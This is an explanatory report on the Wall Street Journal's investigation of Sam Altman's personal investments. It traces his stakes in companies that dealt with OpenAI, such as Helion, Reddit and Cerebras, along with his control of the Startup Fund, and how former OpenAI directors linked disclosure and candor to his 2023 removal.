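# The Wall Street Journal's investigation of Sam Altman's personal investments

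## What the Journal reported in June 2024, and from what sources

On 3 June 2024 the Wall Street Journal published "The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich", an investigation by Berber Jin, Tom Dotan and Keach Hagey into the personal investments of OpenAI's chief executive. The Journal found that Altman controlled holdings worth at least $2.8 billion in early 2024, mostly in startups, and that a growing number of those startups did business with OpenAI. Almost none of this money came from OpenAI. Quartz's account of the findings noted that Altman drew a salary of about $65,000. He held no direct stake in the company.

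OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which could take investors' money in return for a capped share of any profits. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. In June 2024 the board had eight members and no outside investor held a seat, according to a news report that the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024) reproduced.

A conflict of interest exists when someone who makes a decision for an organization could gain personally from it, whether or not the person acts on that interest. An executive who owns part of a power company has a conflict when he chooses his employer's electricity supplier, even if he picks the cheapest bid. The usual remedy is recusal, which means stepping aside from the decision. Recusals vary a lot in scope, so the word means little unless that scope is specified. The executive might leave the room for the vote but still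 introduce the two companies or suggest a price.

The reporters worked from investment filings and interviews with dozens of founders, investors and friends of Altman. The Journal disclosed that its owner, News Corp, has a deal to supply OpenAI with content. If that deal affected the coverage, it probably made the coverage gentler.

Altman himself estimated that his venture funds had invested in more than 400 companies. Business Insider's *Sam Altman has reportedly invested in more than 400 companies* (2024) used the figure in its headline, and Fortune (2025) later repeated it. Natasha Mascarenhas had already reported a count of around 400 in The Information, a technology publication, when Altman was 38. The two counts agree, but both may have come from Altman.

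### How the portfolio grew

Altman came to investing through Y Combinator, a program that gives very young startups a little money and advice in exchange for shares. He joined its first group of founders in 2005 with Loopt, a company that tracked phone users' locations. Loopt did poorly. Its buyer paid little more than the company had raised from investors, according to Massa and Galpotthawela's (2024) Bloomberg article, *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*.

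The investments went much better. In 2009 Altman paid $15,000 for 2% of Stripe, a payments company that had barely started. Investors valued it at $65 billion by the time of the Journal's article. In his blog post *Black Swan Seed Rounds*, however, Altman dated his first seed investments (the earliest money a startup takes from outsiders) to 2010 and said he became much more active in 2012. Of the roughly 40 companies the post covers, five had risen about a hundredfold in value. If he had invested equally in each company, those five alone would have been worth about 12.5 times his total investment. Altman measured the companies' gains on paper, using each one's latest funding round or offer.

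In 2012 Altman started Hydrazine, a venture fund that later became his family office, the firm that manages his holdings. Two years later he became president of Y Combinator, where he saw a steady supply of new companies before most other investors had heard of them. The job also came with a conflict of interest. When a Y Combinator partner puses personal money into one startup in the current group, outside investors take it as a recommendation of that startup and a warning about the others. *YC Investment Policy and Email List* (Altman, 2014) tightened the existing rule, which had let partners invest once a startup had raised $500,000, or three weeks after Demo Day, the event at which the startups present themselves to investors. Partners now had to wait for a longer period after Demo Day, or for the company's first large funding round. Altman conceded that the old rule had not done enough,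 and he kept the power to make exceptions. So a decade before the Journal's article, he was already managing conflicts between an organization's work and its leaders' private investments, by restricting when people could invest rather than forbidding it.

Altman built one of his larger stakes, in the discussion site Reddit, between 2014 and 2021. He led a $50 million funding round in 2014, which means he organized it but did not necessarily supply all the money. Fortune (2024) reported that he invested $50 million in another round in 2021 and $10 million more later that year. He sat on Reddit's board through 2021.

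By then Altman had left Y Combinator (in 2019) to run OpenAI, and his investments had become larger and fewer. He led a $500 million round in the nuclear fusion company Helion in 2021 and put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on lengthening human life. Massa and Galpotthawela quoted him telling MIT Technology Review that he had put all his "liquid net worth" into the two companies. He also kept raising outside money while running OpenAI. Fortune (2023) obtained documents showing that the University of Michigan's endowment had invested with Hydrazine a second time. An endowment manager described the university as the only outside investor in Hydrazine's fourth fund.

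### Borrowing against startup shares

In 2019 Altman arranged a line of credit with JPMorgan Chase, pledging startup shares as collateral. He used the credit to fund further investments, according to a Business Today (2026) report on the Journal's later coverage.

The following example of such an arrangement uses invented figures, not Altman's terms. Suppose an investor holds startup shares worth $100 million, and a bank will lend up to 30% of the value of whatever he pledges. He pledges the shares, borrows $30 million, buys more startup shares with it and pledges those too. He now has $130 million of shares and $30 million of debt. Because he has sold nothing, he owes no tax on his gains so far and keeps any future rise in the value of the original shares.

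If every share rises by half, he has $195 million of shares, or $165 million after the debt, compared with $150 million if he hadn't borrowed. If every share falls by half, he has $65 million of shares, or $35 million after the debt, compared with $50 million if he hadn't borrowed. Interest makes both results with borrowing somewhat worse.

The fall also puts the loan over the bank's limit. At 30%, collateral of $65 million supports a loan of only $19.5 million, so the investor must find $10.5 million in cash or pledge another $35 million of shares. If he can raise cash only by selling pledged shares, he has to sell $15 million of them, because each sale reduces the collateral as well as the debt. If he can do none of this, the bank can take the shares and, depending on the contract, pursue his other property.

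Shares in private companies are harder to borrow against. They have no daily price, so a fall in value may show up all at once, when the company raises money at a lower valuation. Selling them takes a willing buyer and often the company's consent, so banks tend to want something besides the shares. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Japanese investment group SoftBank tried to borrow $10 billion against its stake in OpenAI, and that it reopened stalled talks by offering a corporate guarantee. The guarantee would give the banks a claim on SoftBank itself if the shares were not enough.

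Borrowing against shares also bears on conflicts of interest because it gives a shareholder an added reason to want the valuation to stay high. If it drops, the shareholder can be forced to act. A contract with a large, famous customer can help keep a startup's valuation up. These general incentives do not show that the debt line influenced any decision Altman made.

### Where the filings stop

The best-documented holding is Reddit, because the company had to name its large shareholders before it went public in March 2024. Its draft prospectus listed 12.16 million shares under "entities affiliated with Sam Altman" at the end of 2023, or 9.1% of the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024) gave 8.7%, from the version Reddit made public in February. The number of Altman's shares is the same in both, so Reddit must have divided by a different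 total. At the $6.5 billion valuation the Journal expected for the offering, 8.7% would have been worth about $570 million.

The filing does not show how much of the profit on the Reddit shares would go to Altman himself. US securities rules treat a person as the "beneficial owner" of shares if he has the power to vote or sell them, even if someone else keeps the profit. About 81% of the Reddit shares were in one fund, Hydrazine Capital II, and most of the rest were in funds of Apollo Projects, another Altman investment firm, and in a company named Altman Holdco. If other people have money in those funds, part of the gain belongs to them. Fortune reported in 2023 that Hydrazine had invested money from Altman's brothers and friends as well as his own.

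Filings showed that Altman owned more than 75% of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which buys stakes in young AI companies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Massa and Galpotthawela that Altman had put none of his own money into the fund and would not profit from it.

Filings also give only partial information about borrowing. Reddit disclosed that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had pledged 1.5 million shares to secure a personal line of credit, but it listed no pledge for the Altman entities. The disclosure rule for pledged shares covers directors and executives, and Altman was no longer either at Reddit, so the lack of a listed pledge is not evidence that his shares weren't securing a loan.

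Outsiders have much less information about stakes in private companies. Startups do not normally publish a list of their owners, so reporters usually learn the size of a stake from a source, often unnamed, and estimate its value from the latest funding round. If Altman still held the 2% of Stripe he bought in 2009, it would be worth $1.3 billion at a $65 billion valuation, nearly half of the Journal's total. But each later funding round creates new shares, which reduces existing owners' percentages, and Altman may have sold some of his shares, so an estimate based only on the 2009 purchase could be far off.

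Other news organizations also estimated Altman's wealth and reached different figures. In March 2024 Massa and Galpotthawela put his fortune at at least $2 billion for the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. Using filings and their own estimates, they traced $1.2 billion to Hydrazine funds and $434 million to Apollo Projects. They left out companies where they could not establish his stake, such as Elon Musk's Neuralink. The Daily Beast's *Forbes Declares OpenAI’s Sam Altman a Billionaire Thanks to Bold Investments* reported that Forbes also counted him a billionaire because of his startup investments.

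These totals do not really contradict one another, since each is a minimum and the Journal's covers holdings Altman *controlled*. The $2.8 billion figure probably understates the portfolio, because it omits undisclosed stakes, but it could overstate his personal wealth, because it includes other investors' shares of the funds and does not subtract whatever he owes the bank. It also dates quickly. Fortune estimated that the Reddit stake alone was worth about $1.4 billion by the end of October 2024.

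### A chief executive paid by other companies

The Journal's argument depends more on where Altman's money was invested than on the exact total. Most chief executives of large companies own a good deal of the company they run, but Altman's wealth was in other companies, including some that sold to OpenAI or bought from it.

If a company overpays a supplier by $100 million and its chief executive owns 5% of the supplier, he gains about $5 million through that stake, before taxes. If he also owns 7% of his own company, he loses about $7 million there, so the overpayment leaves him worse off. If he owns none of his own company, nothing offsets the gain. He can also benefit without any overpayment, because a fairly priced contract can still raise a supplier's valuation. Quartz noted that Reddit's stock jumped 13% on the news of its licensing deal with OpenAI.

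Boards of listed companies usually deal with this by limiting executives' large outside stakes and tying their wealth to the company's own stock. Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026) contrasted this practice with Altman's position. Deals with insiders also need someone else's approval. Reddit's policy as a listed company, for example, requires its audit committee to review any transaction above $120,000 with a director, an executive or a large shareholder. Jin raised the problem again in April 2026 on The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *Sam Altman's Tangled Web of Investments*, saying that the holdings are so opaque that outsiders struggle to tell whether a given decision serves OpenAI or its chief executive.

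Altman has presented his lack of equity as a safeguard. *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports two reasons he gave at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023: he already had "enough money", and he wanted most of the nonprofit's directors, of whom he was one, to be independent of the company. His only financial interest in OpenAI was a small one through Y Combinator, which he considered immaterial. He had told a Senate hearing earlier that year that he held no equity and did the job because he loved it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and mentored Altman, gave the New York Times another motive, saying that "he likes power".

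A director who owns part of the for-profit arm has a reason to favor profit over the nonprofit's mission, and the safeguard removes that reason by requiring that the director own none of it. But it covers only shares in OpenAI, so a director can meet the requirement and still own a large part of a company that OpenAI is about to pay.

Investors saw Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI as a defect because they like a chief executive to have "skin in the game". *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) quoted a venture capitalist who would normally worry about a chief executive without it. By September 2024, a plan under consideration would have given Altman 7% of OpenAI, worth about $10.5 billion at the valuation then under discussion. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the board had talked about equity but said it had discussed no specific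 figures and decided nothing.

A stake of that size would have weakened the incentive the Journal described without removing it. In the example above, a chief executive with 7% of his own company and 20% of the supplier still makes a net gain of $13 million. The stake would also have brought back the conflict with the nonprofit's mission that Altman said he was trying to avoid.

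## What records show about the companies that dealt with OpenAI

The fullest list of Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners became public nearly two years after the Journal's article, during the trial of Musk v. Altman, which began in Oakland in April 2026. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued over its change from nonprofit to for-profit. On 12 May, while Altman was testifying, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their fair market value on 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that the largest holdings were in Helion ($1.7 billion), Stripe ($633 million) and Retro Biosciences ($258 million). The others listed were Reddit (whose shares Altman had sold by then), Cerebras (chips), Lattice (software for managing staff),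 Humane (an AI device), Software Applications (AI software) and Formation Bio (drug development).

The three largest stakes total about $2.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of it in Helion. The exhibit is better evidence than reporters' earlier estimates from funding rounds because it includes stakes that did not appear in any public filing, and Altman confirmed the main entry under oath. Its values for private companies are still estimates. The exhibit also has little detail about the contracts, so that information comes from testimony, company statements and, for some of the most awkward episodes, people the Journal did not name.

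### Helion

Helion, a company in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which nobody has yet done commercially. Altman recruited the company into Y Combinator, became Helion's chairman in 2015 and supplied $375 million of the $500 million it raised in 2021. Under cross-examination, he confirmed that he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reported.

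Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the proposed power contract seemed to her "super out of left field" and a major bet on speculative technology. She also said that the board knew Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had financial interests in Helion, and that neither man voted, according to Local News Matters (2026). Because Zilis is a longtime associate of Musk, her criticism of the deal deserves somewhat less weight than her account of the disclosure and the vote, which helps Altman.

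People outside OpenAI also knew about Altman's connection to Helion. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, agreed to buy at least 50 megawatts from Helion's first plant, starting in 2028. That November Latitude Media quoted Mark Molumphy, a corporate governance lawyer, as saying that Altman's position raised a "host of possible issues". Half a year later, the Journal revealed that OpenAI itself was negotiating to buy vast quantities of electricity from Helion. It reported that Altman, who was still Helion's chairman, had recused himself from those talks.

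OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. The agreement probably does not oblige OpenAI to buy anything. Altman called it "a way for us to have the opportunity to do that" in the future, and said OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a later Journal investigation, also describes the agreement as non-binding. The two accounts agree even though Altman had reason to minimize the deal and Wallstreetcn, which calls OpenAI his private cash machine, had reason to exaggerate it. Only the contract's wording would show whether OpenAI owes Helion anything, such as a fee, if it never buys power.

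In April 2026 the Journal reported that Altman had asked OpenAI to put about $500 million into a funding round in which Helion hoped to raise $1 billion. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. According to Business Today's long summary of the article, Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. Helion had expected its seventh prototype to produce electricity in 2024, according to a June report by Axios (2024).

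A $1.65 billion stake in a company worth $5.4 billion is about 31%, which fits with Altman's testimony that he owned about a third. At a $35 billion valuation, that stake would have been worth nearly $11 billion, or about $10.4 billion after dilution if the valuation included the $1 billion of new money. Either way, he would have gained roughly $9 billion on paper, and OpenAI would have supplied half of the cash in the round that set the price. The deal fell through because OpenAI declined to invest.

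Altman proposed the investment but had no part in the formal decision. Employees who reviewed it doubted that Helion's technology was viable, the Journal reported. Some avoided an internal channel for discussing the deal because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. Altman had also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. These details come from people the Journal did not name, so they carry less weight than the exhibit or the testimony. OpenAI's refusal counts in its favor, since its own chief executive had proposed the investment and would have made billions from it.

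OpenAI did agree to a second power deal. On 23 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing one source, that OpenAI and Helion were discussing a deal that would guarantee OpenAI a share of Helion's output, initially 12.5%. The talks centered on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035. Helion told Reuters only that it had announced no new customers beyond Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor. The Journal later described the outcome as a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce.

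That is a thousand times the 50 megawatts in the Microsoft deal, and Helion has yet to finish its first power plant. Axios described the terms under discussion as a basic framework with many conditions still to meet, including the choice of a site. A right to buy power may cost OpenAI very little if Helion never builds the plants, but it can still be worth a lot to Helion, which has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Altman testified that he knew of this second agreement but was not familiar with its details.

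On the day of the Axios report, Altman announced that he had left Helion's board. He said he could no longer serve on both boards while the companies explored working together "at significant scale" (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*, 2026). He kept his shares and promised to stay out of the negotiations (Business Today, 2026). Leaving the board ended his duty to look after Helion's interests but didn't change his financial interest, which was the larger part of the conflict.

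Without OpenAI's money, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. Helion (2026) announced in June that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which includes the new cash. If Altman still owned 31% just before the round, his stake was worth about $4.6 billion afterwards. Wallstreetcn puts it at $4.1 billion or more, which would fit if Helion had issued other new shares in the meantime.

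The June round is also the closest thing to a market test of the $500 million proposal, and investors paid less than half the price OpenAI would have paid. Even that price may be too high, since Thrive Capital, which led the round, is a major investor in OpenAI and has close ties to Altman, though several other new investors joined it. It is hard to say how much the OpenAI contract contributed to Helion's rise from a $5.4 billion valuation. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* connected the financing to surging demand for electricity from AI data centers, which would have helped Helion even without the contract.

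### Reddit

Altman's stake in Reddit is easier to check because the company's shares trade publicly. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay to use Reddit's content in ChatGPT and other products. At the time, Altman and entities he controlled owned 7.6% of Reddit, according to Jin and colleagues. The percentage was lower than in Reddit's earlier filings because the company had issued new shares when it went public.

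Reddit's share price rose 10% after the announcement, which increased the value of Altman's holding by $69 million to $754 million. (Quartz reported a 13% rise, probably because it used the price at a different hour.) Altman's holding was 7.6% of the company, so Reddit as a whole gained about $900 million in value. That was more than four times the $200 million that GeekWire reported as the value of the deal, presumably because investors expected more business to follow. Even if Reddit had kept all the payments as profit, Altman's share of them would have been only about $15 million.

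The $69 million was a paper gain, and Reddit's share price later moved much more for other reasons. *Sam Altman's decade-old investment in Reddit is now worth over a billion* (Confino, 2024) describes a 40% jump in one day in October 2024 after a strong earnings report, which would have added about $400 million to the stake. Altman had sold by the end of 2025. His profit from the May 2024 rise depends on when he sold and at what price.

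Reports also differ on what Altman's stake was worth when Reddit went public in March 2024. Some give $413 million and others more than $600 million, and both are right. His 12.16 million shares were worth $413 million at the offering price of $34 and $613 million at the first day's closing price of $50.44.

OpenAI said in a 2024 blog post that Altman had not led the partnership talks, but his testimony indicated that he was involved in them. When Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in spearheading the negotiations, Altman replied that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He also said that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. The blog post and the testimony can both be true, but the post gave readers little reason to think he was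 involved.

### Cerebras

Accounts of Altman's stake in Cerebras, which makes chips for running AI models, range from $3.2 million to about $30 million because they value the same shares at different prices. Court documents listed 89,373 shares, worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, according to Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*. That works out to about $36 a share, the price in Cerebras's 2025 funding round. Cerebras went public on 14 May 2026, two days after Molo showed the exhibit. The stake was worth $16 million at the offer price of $185, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, and about $31 million when trading opened at $350.

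Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with the company worth more than $10 billion and agreed to lend it $1 billion. By April the deal had grown to $20 billion, about forty times Cerebras's revenue for the previous year, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). During an earlier attempt to go public, investors had worried that Cerebras depended too heavily on customers in Abu Dhabi, so the contract must have helped the new offering. Altman also helped by praising the company's chips in a promotional video.

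Altman had a conflict of interest with Cerebras, but his personal incentive was small, and it's hard to see it driving a $20 billion decision. The Information's figures imply that Cerebras was worth about $35 billion at the offer price, which makes his share about 0.05%. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $100 million, about $50,000 would reach him through that stake. The same overpayment to Helion would bring him about $31 million. OpenAI also negotiated a potential stake of up to 10% in Cerebras for itself, and Weinberg wrote in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that OpenAI's windfall could eventually top $5 billion.

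### Stripe, Retro Biosciences, Oklo and Rain AI

Stripe handles payments for ChatGPT subscriptions. At a valuation of $65 billion or more, Altman's $633 million stake is less than 1% of the company, so sales or dilution must have reduced his original 2%. Because OpenAI is one of many Stripe customers, its contract probably didn't change the value of his stake much.

Retro is a much smaller company, and Altman matters more to it. Prakash (2023) reported in *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million* that Altman provided all of the $180 million Retro started with. OpenAI and Retro then built GPT-4b micro, a language model for redesigning the proteins that turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. MIT Technology Review described the project in January 2025. That August, OpenAI announced that the redesigned proteins had raised markers of this change more than fiftyfold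 in lab tests. Retro got the work of OpenAI's researchers and a famous partner, both of which can help a young company raise money. But a research partnership has no obvious market price, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether OpenAI got a fair return.

Oklo designs small nuclear reactors that work by fission, or splitting atoms. In July 2023 it announced plans to go public through a shell company of Altman's, Latitude Media reported. Such a company raises money on the stock market, then merges with a private company to make it publicly traded. The merger closed in May 2024, and Altman chaired Oklo until he stepped down in 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* compared his stepping down with his later exit from Helion. Oklo was not among the nine companies in the court exhibit, which suggests it had not done business with OpenAI.

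The exhibit did not include the chip startup Rain AI either. Wired reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent in 2019 to spend $51 million on Rain's chips, and that Altman had personally invested more than $1 million in the company. The letter was not binding. OpenAI planned to spend the $51 million if the chips arrived, and the letter is not evidence that it paid Rain anything.

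### Stoke Space and the Journal's later count

Some proposals never became contracts. The Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Kent, Washington, in the summer of 2025. He suggested that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake, and his pitch included building data centers in space. Altman's family office, Hydrazine, already owned shares in Stoke. The deal would have created an especially direct conflict of interest, because selling shareholders want the highest price and the buyer wants the lowest. People close to OpenAI later told the Journal that the talks were no longer active. In February 2026, Altman publicly called the idea of data centers in space "ridiculous".

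In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a startup working on brain-computer interfaces. Altman helped start the company and sits on its board, so his loyalties are divided, but he holds no equity in it and does not stand to gain as a shareholder.

In June 2026 the Journal published a wider count. According to Wallstreetcn, it identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio, in computing, energy and biomedicine, at least ten of which had made or discussed deals with OpenAI. The court exhibit lists nine companies but includes only those that had done business with OpenAI, so the two numbers are roughly consistent. The true number of companies with such ties could be higher, because the Journal identified only about a fifth of the 400 or more investments that Altman has estimated.

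All of these records show more clearly that Altman stood to gain than why OpenAI made a deal. Someone who believes in fusion might invest in a fusion company and also recommend it to his employer, and the paperwork would look the same if he had recommended it for the money. It is easier, in principle, to investigate whether the terms were fair, because other companies have made similar purchases. Google, for example, has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a rival of Helion, so it isn't strange for an AI company to order power from a fusion plant that doesn't exist yet. A proper comparison would need the prices and conditions in both contracts. Some of these may appear in OpenAI's S-1, the registration document that a US company files before selling shares to the public, which must disclose deals in which its executives have an interest. Altman has said that the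 offering will not come before 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

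## What former directors said about disclosure and candor

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) said the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples and did not mention his investments. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) recounts that Altman returned five days later, after employees protested. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

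Using the Journal's findings about the portfolio to interpret that announcement merges three claims: that Altman had conflicts of interest, that he failed to disclose them, and that the directors removed him for it. The court exhibit and his own testimony establish the conflicts. The evidence on disclosure is mixed, since directors knew about his stake in Helion but apparently not that he owned a venture fund bearing OpenAI's name. In explaining the removal, Toner and McCauley have both described a much wider loss of trust.

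The Journal is the main source linking Altman's portfolio as a whole to his removal. In 2024 it reported, citing people familiar with the directors' thinking, that some directors felt they knew too little about Altman's holdings to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. It listed this among several concerns. In April 2026 the Journal wrote that his potential conflicts had "contributed" to the removal, which could mean they played only a minor role.

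Recusal only works if somebody knows when to ask for it. If a chief executive doesn't mention that he owns part of a supplier, the other directors have no reason to keep him out of the discussion. The board needs a list if he has around 400 outside stakes, rather than three that he could bring up as each became relevant.

### Statements under their own names

Toner gave her first long interview on the subject to the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had withheld information for years, "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman gave them inaccurate information about safety processes, and that he lied to other directors to get her off the board. In her only example about his finances, she said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup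 Fund, though he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that checks her claims one by one, found no public statement in which Altman said he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The closest was his narrower remark to the Senate that he had no equity in the company. Toner may have meant private conversations. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that she later testified, in a deposition for Musk v. Altman, that Altman sat on the board as a "supposedly independent" director, which she took to mean one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Her complaint may therefore rest as much on how OpenAI classified him as on anything he said.

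Altman had one acknowledged interest, the small indirect one through Y Combinator. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* quotes deposition testimony that OpenAI's website had shown this interest "for as long as I can remember". The article does not name the witness, so the quotation needs some caution, but it suggests that Altman had not hidden the interest. The same witness found it strange that a sitting chief executive counted as independent.

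Jurors watched Toner's video deposition at the trial in May 2026. According to The Verge's live coverage, she attributed Altman's removal to a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candor, not to any one act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman.

McCauley's video testimony followed the same lines. She sorted the board's concerns into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, according to Local News Matters. In the part of her deposition that Heath published, a lawyer put six incidents to her, and she confirmed that each had counted or had made the board's concerns worse:

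- Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that a safety board had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped a joint safety review
- his silence before the release of ChatGPT
- his false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board
- his false report that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review

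None of the six incidents involves an investment. The lawyer chose them, so the list may be incomplete, and "resistance to oversight" could include a failure to report outside holdings. Still, if Altman's portfolio had been central to McCauley's decision, at least one of the two accounts would probably mention it.

Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023 and took no part in Altman's removal, criticized the Helion deal itself rather than any lack of disclosure. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, she testified that the deal gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. But the first concern she raised internally about Altman was the unannounced release of ChatGPT.

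Keach Hagey, one of the three reporters on the Journal's 2024 investigation, reconstructed Altman's removal in a March 2025 article and then in a book. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, lists about ten key facts from the article, including the Startup Fund. Thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thinks he deserved to lose his job, but mainly for a reason other than money. Thezvi considers the false report about McCauley sufficient grounds by itself.

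### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The Startup Fund began in 2021 and backed companies such as Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. By May 2023 it reported $175 million in commitments from investors, including Microsoft. In February 2024, Axios (2024) reported that Altman, rather than OpenAI or its nonprofit, owned what looked like an ordinary corporate venture fund.

A venture fund has a general partner, who runs it and chooses the investments, and limited partners, who supply most of the money. The general partner usually collects an annual fee and a share of the profits, often 20%. If a $175 million fund doubled its money, a 20% share of the profits would be $35 million. OpenAI has always denied that Altman had any such arrangement. But he did have the general partner's power, since he raised the outside money and made the investment decisions, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

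Toner said in her deposition that the directors learned from an email exchange that Altman owned the fund. At a dinner, founders and investors had asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts with OpenAI's own investors, so he emailed the board, including Altman, to ask. The directors first worried about fairness to OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI was giving engineering time and expertise to the fund's companies and the benefits might go to other people. Then they worried that Altman had not told them about his own position.

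Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on an excerpt from Hagey's book, dates the start of the episode to the summer of 2023 and describes "months of obfuscation" before the directors got the answer. In her published testimony, Toner mentions only a "back-and-forth". The difference matters for judging Altman because correcting an omission as soon as a colleague asks is much more forgivable than putting the colleague off for months.

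OpenAI told Axios that putting the fund "in Sam's name" had been the easiest way to start quickly, given the company's structure, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. By then it had lasted about two years or more. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 29 March 2024 showed that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Ian Hathaway, a partner there since its launch, took control. Quartz reported that OpenAI again said Altman had held no financial interest in the fund.

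In court, Altman explained more fully that he had held the general partner's position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity. Giving the position to any of the others, he said, would have had bad tax consequences. He also said he had never received money from the fund, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). His account fits with OpenAI's earlier reference to its structure, though OpenAI had cited speed rather than tax.

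Toner testified that Altman had a "financial stake" in the fund, which contradicts OpenAI's account unless she meant only legal ownership. The fund's partnership agreement should settle the point, because such agreements specify who receives the fees and profits. Until someone publishes it, OpenAI's version seems more likely. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* notes that the company made its statement during an SEC investigation, when a lie would have been especially risky, and Altman has since repeated the main point under oath.

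But Toner's complaint about disclosure holds even if Altman never made money from the fund, because whoever controlled it could decide which startups received money and help from OpenAI. Axios also asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired. A board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive would want to know that before the vote. OpenAI's explanations address why he owned the fund and whether he profited, but not Toner's objection that the directors had to find out about his ownership from D'Angelo's questions.

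### The WilmerHale review and Altman's side

After Altman returned, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the report. WilmerHale found that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the authority to remove him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

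Both sides can use these findings. WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement had accurately stated the board's reasons, so the complaint about candor was apparently not a cover for something else. The directors could still have been sincerely mistaken in believing that Altman misled them. The phrase "did not mandate removal" is also a weak endorsement of Altman, because it may mean only that the board had no legal duty to dismiss him. The summary does not mention his personal investments, although OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy on the same day.

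Toner and McCauley objected in The Economist that OpenAI had given few specifics and had kept the report from employees and the public. Zilis made a similar complaint at trial. In response to Toner's podcast interview, Taylor cited the review and said he was "disappointed" that she kept returning to these issues, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*.

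Altman said in 2024 that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that two years later he told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings". Directors could still have lacked information they needed, even if he did not intend to deceive them.

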